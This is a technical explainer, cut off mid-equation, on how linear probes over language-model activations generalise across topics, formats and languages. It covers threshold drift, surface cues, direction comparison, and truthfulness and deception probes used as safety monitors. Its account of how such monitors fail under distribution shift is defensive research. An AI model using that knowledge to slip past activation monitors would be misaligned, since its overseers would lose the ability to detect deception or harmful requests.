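# How probes on language-model activations generalise to new data and new languages

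## What a probe is and how its transfer is measured

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and estimates whether the text has some property, such as whether a statement is true or a user's request is harmful. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. Probes often separate positive from negative examples almost perfectly when the test and training examples come from the same collection, but their performance varies a great deal on other material. A probe trained on English questions about one subject may work well on another subject, lose much of its accuracy on long documents, and fail completely in another language. Transfer is a probe's performance on data of a different kind from its training data.

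### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

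Each layer of a language model computes an output and adds it to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, a token's vector equals its original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation here is the value of this vector for one token after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used for the main experiments in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A question of 50 tokens therefore produces 1,600 activations, each a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

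None of those 4,096 numbers has to represent anything on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the model's weights, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for a direction, a vector **w** that assigns a weight to every dimension. The probe's score for an activation **x** is the projection **w**·**x**, which is calculated by multiplying each number in **x** by its weight and adding up the products.

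### Training a probe

A probe is trained on texts labelled 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built the training set for a deception probe from 306 true facts. Each fact appears in two conversations, and in both the assistant begins to state it and breaks off. The conversations differ only in the opening instruction, which describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. Bajwa and Poesio used only the tokens of the unfinished fact as the probe's input, because the word "deceptive" in the instruction would have given away the label. Such a word is a surface cue, which is a feature of wording, format, length or topic that goes with the label in the training data but is not the concept the probe is meant to detect.

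The model then processes each text in a single forward pass, while software records the activations at a chosen layer. The best layer depends on the property. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that true and false statements about the location of cities became distinguishable in the early to middle layers, while correct and incorrect sums became distinguishable only in much later layers. Other groups choose one layer in advance. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used one from the middle of the model in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

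A text has many tokens and the probe must return one score, so the experimenter also needs a pooling rule. The simplest is to use only the last token, whose activation can contain information from the whole text because attention gives it access to every earlier token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose the full stop at the end of each statement after swapping individual activations between a true and a false statement and finding that swaps at the end of the sentence changed the model's true-or-false output. When they tried the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, with all statements ending in "China" grouped together whether true or false.

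Mean pooling averages the scores of all tokens, and maximum pooling keeps the highest. If one token scores 10 and ninety-nine others score 0, the mean is 0.1 and the maximum is 10. Mean pooling can therefore miss a short harmful passage in a long text, while maximum pooling can flag a harmless text because of one stray token. Attention pooling takes a weighted average of the scores. A second trained vector **q** gives token *j* a weight proportional to exp(**q**·**x**ⱼ), and the weights add up to one.

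Two methods of finding the direction account for most linear probes. The difference-of-means method averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

**w** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋

The direction runs from the centre of one group to the centre of the other, and nothing needs optimising. Logistic regression instead models the probability of a positive label:

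p(y = 1 | **x**) = σ(**w**·**x** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, and b is a constant that shifts all scores equally. An optimiser adjusts **w** and b to minimise the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training examples, which grows steeply when the probe assigns high probability to a wrong answer. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, **w** = **Σ**⁻¹(**μ**₊ − **μ**₋), which reduces the weight of directions along which examples with the same label vary widely.

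With 4,096 adjustable weights and about 600 examples, logistic regression can nearly always find a direction that separates the training set, even if the labels are random. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the probe will work on new examples, so experimenters penalise large weights and test on held-out examples.

The last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which the probe flags a text. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted sum of errors on separate validation data. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on innocent security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. These weights reflect a judgement that attacks are rare and that a monitor which interrupts ordinary users is of little use.

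### From measuring instrument to monitor

Linear probes come from research on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to the output of each layer in networks that classify images. They compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without influencing what they measure. In one of these networks, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they probed. No layer can contain more information about an image than the layer before it, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use.

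Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, applied the idea to truthfulness in language models. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and recorded a model's activations for each. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning which facts go together within one subject. Average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for the other, where guessing gives about 50%. For the first model, accuracy depended heavily on the topic, with the best layer reaching 81% on cities and 61% on animals. Accuracy also varied with depth, but it did not improve steadily as Alain and Bengio had seen, and the 20th of 32 layers did better than the last. Later work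 found further limits, including failures on sentences containing "not".

Alain and Bengio asked whether a layer contains certain information, which can be tested on data from the same source as the training data. Developers later began to consider probes as monitors, which receive unlabelled requests on subjects and in languages that the developers did not choose. A model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only the cost of running a small classifier, whereas checking every request with a second language model can double the total cost. Kramár and colleagues report error rates comparable to those of prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, which makes it affordable to check every request. Google has deployed such probes with Gemini. Kramár and colleagues judge probes cost-effective but fragile when the data changes.

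### Source and target distributions

The source distribution is the data researchers train a probe on, and the target distribution is the different data they test it on. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) defines each as a joint probability distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. This distribution is the product of P(x), the frequency of each kind of input, and P(y | x), the probability of a label given the input. The same text can have different labels because annotators disagree. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the source, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples from the target. The target can differ from the source in several ways, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines compactly.

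Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given text stays the same. Most experiments on probe transfer are meant to test this case. Researchers can change the topic by training a probe to detect true statements about cities and testing it on statements about chemical elements. They can also change the format, as Bajwa and Poesio did when they trained a probe for high-stakes situations on single synthetic messages and tested it on real conversations with several turns. To change the language, they can train a probe to detect harmful requests in English and test it on the same requests in Swahili.

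Under prior probability shift, the share of positives changes but the distribution within each class stays the same. Training sets often contain equal numbers of positives and negatives, but only one in many thousands of requests to a public chatbot may be harmful.

Concept shift is a change in what the label means, so that the correct label for the same text can change. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. A new usage policy has the same effect for a monitor, since a request for working exploit code may count as harmful under one company's rules and as legitimate research under another's. A probe that sees only this text can't be right under both policies, because identical text produces identical activations and therefore the same score. The paper calls this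 change of meaning "label shift", but many statisticians use that term for a change in the share of positives.

Real targets usually combine these changes. A new group of users brings new topics and a different proportion of harmful requests. A translator may soften a threat so much that its original label is no longer correct, so part of a fall in measured performance can come from the labels rather than the probe.

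### Ranking and thresholds

Recall is the share of positive examples that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. This curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks the examples in reverse.

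An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a probe scores three harmful English requests 6, 5 and 4 and three harmless ones 3, 2 and 1, and its developers set the threshold at 3.5. Suppose also that translating any of these requests into a second language lowers its score by 3.

| Test data | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUROC | Recall at 3.5 | False-positive rate at 3.5 |
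|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Translation | 3, 2, 1 | 0, −1, −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both together | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |

In translation, every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC stays at 1, but the monitor misses every harmful request. A shift of 3 in the other direction would have left recall at 1 and raised the false-positive rate from 0 to 1. Developers with labelled examples in the second language could move the threshold to 0.5 and restore perfect detection in that language. They could not use 0.5 for both languages, because it would flag every harmless English request. The same problem lowers the AUROC in the last row of the table, because a score of 3 now belongs to both a harmless English request and a harmful translated one. Averaging the AUROCs of the two languages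 would hide this, because the average is 1.

Many papers on probes nevertheless report the AUROC first. Bajwa and Poesio defend this choice, arguing that monitoring depends on the ranking and that thresholds are not comparable between source and target data or between two fitting methods. Their argument suits settings where human reviewers work through the highest-scoring conversations until their time runs out. But a monitor that blocks requests automatically needs a threshold before the target data arrive. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, proposes the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate when the harmless traffic changes.

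Real models show a milder version of the problem in the invented example. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a direction and a threshold in each of 20 domains and tested them in every other domain, giving 380 ordered pairs. AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, and was never below 0.79. The thresholds were set for a false-positive rate of 5%, and the median rate in the new domain was 7%. In the worst twentieth of the pairs, however, the rate was at least 26 to 31%, depending on which pairs the calculation included, and an average over domains would hide these large errors.

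A probe with a high AUROC can also detect poorly even when its threshold still gives the intended false-positive rate. The AUROC summarises the whole curve, including false-positive rates of 30 or 60% that no operator would accept. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for language-model agents, including one that combined activations with information visible from outside the model. On one dataset this monitor had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of the cases when false positives were limited to 5%, below the 80% minimum set before the experiment.

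Precision, the share of flagged texts that are positive, also falls when positives are rare. If half of 1,000 texts are positive, a probe with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 flags 450 correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 95%. If only 10 of the 1,000 are positive, it flags 9 correctly and about 50 wrongly, and precision falls to 15%. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same because each is calculated within a single class. AUROC also stays the same because it compares the scores of positives and negatives regardless of how many there are of each.

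A change of topic can alter the class sizes and the scores together. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audited text classifiers for fake news, not probes. When it held out whole topics, the share of positives fell from 46% to 12%, and one classifier's precision fell from 0.99 to 0.70 while its recall fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. The audit attributes the drop in precision to a threshold that no longer suited the rarer positives, but its figures imply that rarity explains the smaller part of the drop. With an unchanged false-positive rate, precision would have stayed near 0.96. A fall to 0.70 requires that rate to have risen from about 0.6% to about 5.5%.

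## Why a direction that fits one dataset can fail on another

Developers can adjust a threshold that no longer suits the data, but no threshold helps much when a probe ranks the new examples badly. A bad ranking means the direction that separated the training examples does not separate the new ones. This can happen even when the model represents the concept clearly in both datasets. Many directions can separate a few hundred labelled examples, and the one that fits them best may rely on a surface cue.

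### Many directions separate the same examples

Suppose a probe with 4,096 weights is trained on 600 texts. Each text gives one equation relating the weights to its score, and 600 equations cannot determine 4,096 weights. The vectors **v** that satisfy **v**·**x** = 0 for every training activation **x** fill a space of at least 3,496 dimensions. Adding any of these vectors to the probe's direction **w** leaves all 600 training scores unchanged, so both probes make the same training errors. But the activation of a new text will usually have some component along **v**, and the two probes will then give that text different scores. If **v** is long enough, they can classify a large share of new texts differently.

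The labels narrow the choice less than one might expect. Cover's theorem, which *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) applies to neural networks, counts the ways in which a flat boundary through the origin can divide N points in n dimensions, provided that the points have no special alignment:

C(N, n) = 2 × [sum over k from 0 to n − 1 of (N − 1 choose k)]

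If the activations are in general position, a linear probe with n weights can fit all 2ᴺ possible labellings of N texts when N is no larger than n, and exactly half of them when N is twice n. A probe with 4,096 weights can therefore fit even random labels on 600 texts, or the labels for a different concept.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave a wider version of this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes it as the existence of many models that all pass the standard training and validation procedure but differ in properties the procedure does not constrain. One such property is performance on data from another source.

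Every fitting method picks a direction by some rule, and none of the rules described here refers to the concept being probed. The difference of means uses the line between the two class centres. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights favours short weight vectors. Without the penalty, and on separable data, its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B by three standard methods. All three separated the classes cleanly, but along different directions. However, the plots of this result use a different layer for each method, so some of the difference may come from the layers.

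If a probe scores well on held-out examples from its source dataset, memorisation of the training set can't explain the score. *To See or To Please* (2026) assigned random labels to 1,000 activations from each of three models that process images and text. Probes trained on these labels averaged 48 to 49% balanced accuracy on held-out activations, and none exceeded 53% at any layer. Probes that detected whether the model had received a real image reached at least 99%. A high held-out score is therefore good evidence that the direction follows some real difference between the classes, but weak evidence about which difference, because a surface cue found throughout the source dataset also appears in the held-out examples.

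Checking whether a probe's direction is stable has the same limit. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes with 2,049 parameters on only 64 examples each. Such a probe can classify well even when its direction is mostly noise. To test for this, Reblitz-Richardson drew 200 random resamples of the training pairs, refitted the probe on each, and treated a direction as stable if its average cosine similarity with the refitted directions was above 0.8. This test can detect a direction that depends on a few examples. But a probe that follows a cue shared by all the pairs would pass, because every resample contains the same cue.

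### A surface cue in two dimensions

A small example shows how much a surface cue can harm generalisation even with plenty of training data. Suppose that activations have two dimensions, one for the concept and one for a surface cue such as text length. For transfer to another language, the second dimension could instead be a component specific to the training language. Positive examples are centred at (1, 3) and negative ones at (−1, −3), with independent normal noise of variance 1 on each axis.

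The difference of class means is **δ** = (2, 6). Scaling it to length 1 gives the probe direction **w** = (0.316, 0.949), which puts three times as much weight on the cue as on the concept.

The AUROC follows from the distribution of the scores. The score of a random positive example is normal with mean **w**·**μ**₊ and variance ‖**w**‖², where ‖**w**‖ is the length of **w**. The score of a random negative example has mean **w**·**μ**₋ and the same variance. Subtracting the negative score from the positive one gives a normal variable with mean **w**·**δ** and variance 2‖**w**‖². The AUROC is the probability that this variable is above zero:

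AUROC = Φ( **w**·**δ** / (√2 ‖**w**‖) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. On the training distribution, **w**·**δ** is 0.316 × 2 + 0.949 × 6 = 6.32. Dividing by √2 gives 4.47, and Φ(4.47) is above 0.9999.

If positive and negative texts in the target have the same average length, the centres move to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and **δ** becomes (2, 0). The product **w**·**δ** then falls to 0.632, dividing by √2 gives 0.447, and the AUROC is Φ(0.447) = 0.67. A probe that used only the concept, with direction (1, 0), would reach Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. The source-trained probe does worse because it gives the second axis, which now contains only noise, three times the weight of the concept.

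If the cue reverses, the probe does worse than guessing. With centres at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), **δ** is (2, −2) and **w**·**δ** is 0.632 − 1.897 = −1.265. Dividing by √2 gives −0.894, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.19. This reversed cue is a third as strong as the original. If it were as strong as the original, with centres at (1, −3) and (−1, 3), the AUROC would be below 0.001.

| Target | **δ** | Source-trained probe | Concept-only probe | Probe trained on the target |
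|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue as in training | (2, 6) | above 0.999 | 0.92 | above 0.999 |
| Cue removed | (2, 0) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cue reversed | (2, −2) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The concept-only probe scores 0.92 everywhere. An experimenter who chose between probes by their score on held-out source data would nevertheless reject it.

Logistic regression has the same problem. With equal class sizes and this noise, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of a positive label as **δ**·**x**, which is 2x₁ + 6x₂. Logistic regression can represent this function exactly, and with enough data it converges to the weights 2 and 6, the same direction as the difference of means. Linear discriminant analysis also finds this direction, because multiplying by the inverse covariance does not change the direction when the noise is equal on all axes. More source data would not help, because the source distribution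 fully determines the best direction, and the cue is the better evidence within that distribution.

A maximum-margin classifier can rely on the cue even when the concept alone separates the classes perfectly. Without the noise, every positive example lies at (1, 3) and every negative one at (−1, −3). The direction (1, 0), which ignores the cue, makes no errors, but each point is only 1 from the boundary. With the direction (0.316, 0.949), each point is 3.16 from the boundary, so the classifier uses that direction instead. Adding one positive example at (1, −3) and one negative example at (−1, 3) changes the maximum-margin direction to (1, 0).

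Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start from a four-point arrangement of this kind and ask why classifiers in practice keep relying on cues such as background colour. In one experiment, a linear classifier had to distinguish images of the digits 0 to 4 from images of 5 to 9. The image features alone could separate the training images, but the researchers also gave each image an artificial background colour. They raised the share of training images whose colour matched their class from 50% towards 100%, and reversed the match in the test images. As the share rose, the maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy fell. They trace such failures to two effects of the correlation, one on the geometry of the training set and one on the relative numbers of matching and mismatching examples. A few counterexamples are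 therefore enough to stop a classifier relying on the cue in the noiseless case, but not in general.

Balancing the cue works better in theory. If half the texts in each class of the two-dimensional example had the opposite cue, the class centres would lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the difference of means would ignore the second axis. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested a similar remedy on medical images. They retrained only the last layer of a network, which is a linear classifier on activations, using a small dataset balanced across groups. This could improve accuracy for the groups on which the network did worst, but the classifier remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

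One published result resembles the reversed cue. Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on statements that one number is smaller than another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated this test with a classifier that saw only the wording, and it scored 0% on the "smaller than" statements. This is probably because true "larger than" statements tend to start with a high number and true "smaller than" statements with a low one. The published probe scored 7% on Llama-2-13B and 55% on Llama-2-70B, compared with 50% for guessing. The score on the smaller model is close to that of the wording-only classifier, which suggests that the probe followed a similar cue. On the larger model, the probe did not simply reverse the labels, but it barely beat guessing. *How High Is 0.6?* calls the wording-only result a transfer floor and argues for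 comparing transferred probes with this floor as well as with chance.

### Comparing the directions of two probes

When a probe fails because its direction is wrong for the target, the usual way to measure how far that direction is from a good one is the cosine of the angle between them. For directions **u** and **w**, the cosine is **u**·**w** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**w**‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

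The ordinary cosine treats all dimensions alike, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the activations in their datasets had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. A probe's weight on a direction in which activations barely vary has almost no effect on its scores. The training data therefore hardly constrain that weight, so it can differ greatly from one probe to the next, and the ordinary cosine counts the difference in full.

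Suppose that activations vary independently on three dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.01 on the other two. Two probes with directions (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.01. Their scores still have a correlation of 0.99, because the weight of 10 contributes a standard deviation of only 0.1 to each score, while the shared first dimension contributes 1. The two probes therefore rank texts almost identically.

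Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this with the covariance matrix **Σ** of the test activations:

cos_Σ(**u**, **w**) = **u**ᵀ**Σw** / ( √(**u**ᵀ**Σu**) √(**w**ᵀ**Σw**) )

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test texts, and the denominator is the product of the standard deviations of those scores. The measure is therefore the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores.

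Ying and colleagues trained truthfulness probes on several kinds of true and false statement and tested each probe on the other kinds. For each pair of training and test domains, they used the ordinary cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine to compare the probe with one trained on the test domain. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across domains (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs, including pairs with AUROCs as different as 0.99 and 0.60. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

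A follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the result to other models, layers and concepts, including author gender and news topic. R² was above 0.93 for the Mahalanobis cosine in all eight conditions, while for the ordinary cosine it ranged from 0.06 to 0.72. On general language benchmarks, correcting only for the variance of each coordinate gave an R² of 0.002, compared with 0.936 for the full covariance matrix, so the correlations between coordinates matter.

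The follow-up also proves why the relation is so close. Let *s* be the distance between the mean scores of the two classes on the target, divided by the standard deviation of scores within a class. With balanced classes and normally distributed scores, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), the formula from the worked example with a general covariance. When the best possible direction separates the target classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine between the source probe and that direction approaches s/√(4 + s²). At *s* = 1 the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76, and at *s* = 2 they are 0.71 and 0.92. Both curves flatten as *s* grows, at such similar rates that plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

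The Mahalanobis cosine and the AUROC both depend on how well the source probe separates the target classes, so a close relation between them follows largely from their definitions and would hold for almost any concept. Given the proof, an R² of 0.98 does not show that the model has a general representation of truth. The relation also stops following a single straight line under some common conditions. R² fell to 0.79 when the reference probe was a difference of means, and to 0.84 in a simulation that mixed balanced datasets with ones in which as few as 0.4% of examples were positive.

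The measure also does not forecast transfer from source data alone. The covariance matrix requires only unlabelled target texts, but the reference probe requires labelled ones, which are enough to calculate the source probe's AUROC directly. The measure can explain a failure that has already happened, by showing that the source probe's scores hardly correlate with those of a probe that works. The follow-up suggests replacing the labelled reference with a direction found by unsupervised methods, which would allow a forecast, but leaves this to future work.

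A change of model poses the same problem as a change of data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the change in AUROC ranged only from −0.011 to +0.027. Tsatsos inverted the Gaussian formula to convert each AUROC into a class separation, √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC). If rotation were the only cause of loss and each class varied equally in every direction, the old probes would have kept 82 to 86% of the separation that new probes achieved on the reasoning models. They kept 88 to 98%. Part of the rotation may therefore lie in directions that barely affect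 the old probes' scores, though Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory because it rests on four models.

### Finding out why a transfer failed

A probe can fail on a target dataset because the activations there lack the information, in which case developers need another layer or another model. The activations may instead encode the information along another direction, in which case developers need different training data. Or only the best threshold may have changed, and developers then need only enough labelled target examples to reset it. Developers can tell most of these cases apart by measuring two AUROCs on labelled target data, that of the source probe and that of a new probe trained on part of the target data and tested on the rest.

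| Diagnosis | Source probe's AUROC on the target | Target-trained probe's AUROC | Effect of a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the threshold has moved | high | high | removes most errors |
| Information lies along another direction | low | high | leaves many errors |
| Information is absent or a linear probe cannot read it | low | low | leaves many errors |

A pure threshold failure occurs when the scores of both classes shift together, as in the invented example where translation lowered every score by 3. The domain transfers in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* come close to this case. When the researchers converted scores into probabilities, the average gap between those probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.023 within a domain and 0.156 across domains.

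In other transfers, the threshold no longer fits and the probe also ranks examples less accurately. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a benchmark in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, and set a threshold that caught 90% of its unsafe requests. On OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors, the same threshold caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic requests. AUROC also fell, from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84, so a new threshold could fix only part of the failure. Tsatsos did not train a probe on OR-Bench, so we cannot tell whether a different direction would have worked better there.

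*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) measured the effect of choosing a new threshold. Its probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad contrast between harmful and harmless requests, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on closely matched pairs. At the original thresholds, they flagged 69 to 99% of the harmless requests in these pairs. With new thresholds chosen on matched examples, error rates were still 23 to 33%. The original thresholds were therefore not the only cause of the errors, and the study does not establish what else was.

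A low AUROC for the source probe and a high one for a probe trained on the target data suggest that the information lies along another direction. An AUROC far below 0.5 also shows that the information is present, because reversing the sign of the scores would turn 0.19 into 0.81. Neither result shows whether one direction could work for both datasets. Experimenters can test this by training a single probe on both and evaluating it on held-out examples from each. Ying and colleagues did this with truthfulness and found a direction that worked in all their domains, including pairs where a probe trained on one domain had scored close to chance on the other. The separate source datasets had not singled out this direction.

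A low AUROC for the target-trained probe is harder to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result weak evidence that a property is absent, because it shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at the chosen layer and token. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives three reasons why probes for social bias miss a property: the signal is too weak, the examples are too few, or the classes lie along a curve, so no flat boundary can separate them. In its experiments on real activations, more flexible probes did worse than linear ones when trained on as many examples as an audit would typically have. Before concluding that the information is absent, experimenters would do better to try other layers and tokens and to check whether the score is still rising as they add examples.

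A high AUROC for the target-trained probe can also be misleading, because the target dataset may have its own cues. When the cue reverses in the two-dimensional example, the target-trained probe scores 0.98 and the concept-only probe 0.92, and the extra 0.06 comes from the reversed cue. *Excess Separability* recommends two controls: a probe trained on random labels, and the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences alone. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, for example, the best probe scored 0.97, which is 47 points above chance but only 17 points above a baseline that used surface features. If a target-trained probe does no better than such a baseline, its high score is not evidence that the activations contain the concept, and the source probe may have failed only because it did not use the target's cue.

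## Changing the topic and the kind of statement: truthfulness probes

Truthfulness suits experiments on transfer because researchers can change a statement's topic or grammar and still know whether it is true. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" are both true, so a probe that detects truth should give both a high score. Early probes often did not. Researchers trying to explain this asked whether language models represent truth in one way or in several.

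### The dispute over negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers did much better than guessing on a topic left out of their training data. The wording of the sentences does not seem to explain this, because the same kind of network averaged only 54% accuracy when Azaria and Mitchell trained it on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model.

Transfer was weaker on 245 statements that one of the models, OPT-6.7b, had generated. Accuracy was 56 to 64%, depending on the layer, and AUROC was 0.66 to 0.76. The classifier labelled about 70% of these statements true, although human judges judged only 49% to be true. Choosing a new threshold using 30% of the statements raised accuracy on the rest to between 65% and 71%, so a badly placed threshold had caused part of the loss.

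Nearly all the training sentences were affirmative. Azaria and Mitchell showed the classifier's scores for two extra sentences with a negation, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both sentences are false and both scores were correctly low, but a classifier that treated every negation as a sign of falsehood would also have given them low scores.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested negation systematically. They rebuilt the classifiers on LLaMA-30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and wrote negated versions of the sentences about scientific facts and companies. About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

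| Test sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, negated companies in training | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies, no negations in training | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies, negated facts in training | 60% | 63% | 57% |

Five of the six classifiers trained without negations did worse than guessing on negated sentences. Adding negations from the other topic, along with the affirmative versions of the test sentences, helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

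They found a similar problem in contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. The method takes pairs made of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, training minimises the average of

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that detects truth makes both terms small, but so does a probe that gives 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one. On LLaMA-30b, training almost always produced the second kind of probe. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was 50 to 57%. At two of the three layers, the average output was at least 0.97 for affirmative sentences and below 0.04 for negated ones. Burns and colleagues normalise the activations of each group separately to prevent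 this solution, but that did not work here.

Levinstein and Herrmann also raised an objection that does not depend on negation. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, and most of these are also widely believed, easy to check and present in textbooks. A probe for "commonly believed" would do as well on this data as a probe for truth, but would fail on the disputed or little-known statements for which people most want a lie detector. Training without labels does not help, because the probabilities that a statement is and is not "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1. Better datasets can exclude some of these alternatives, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that a dataset limited to statements people can label correctly can exclude all of them.

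### A direction that reverses with negation

Marks and Tegmark responded to this dispute with simpler, more uniform datasets. The statements in each dataset followed one sentence template and covered one topic, such as the location of cities or the meaning of Spanish words. They concerned facts that the models had very probably learned. Separate datasets contained negations of these statements and combinations of them joined by "and" or "or".

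Marks and Tegmark used the negated datasets to rule out the possibility that a probe was detecting only how probable a text was, not whether it was true. For affirmative statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the sentence. For negated ones the correlation was −0.63, because the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. A probe that ranks true statements above false ones in both datasets therefore can't be relying on probability alone.

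They then plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variance. In LLaMA-2-13B, the main direction for statements about cities also separated true from false statements in several other datasets. The directions from false to true for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then roughly perpendicular, and aligned in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark suggested that two features could produce this pattern, truth and perhaps close association, such as the link between Beijing and China. Close association correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones, so training on both kinds of statement should cancel out the association and leave the truth feature. Probes trained on affirmative and negated statements about one topic transferred to other topics and to new sentence forms, while probes trained only on affirmative statements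 failed on negated ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into an equation. They approximated the activation of each statement by

**a** ≈ **μ** + τ**t**_G + τp**t**_P

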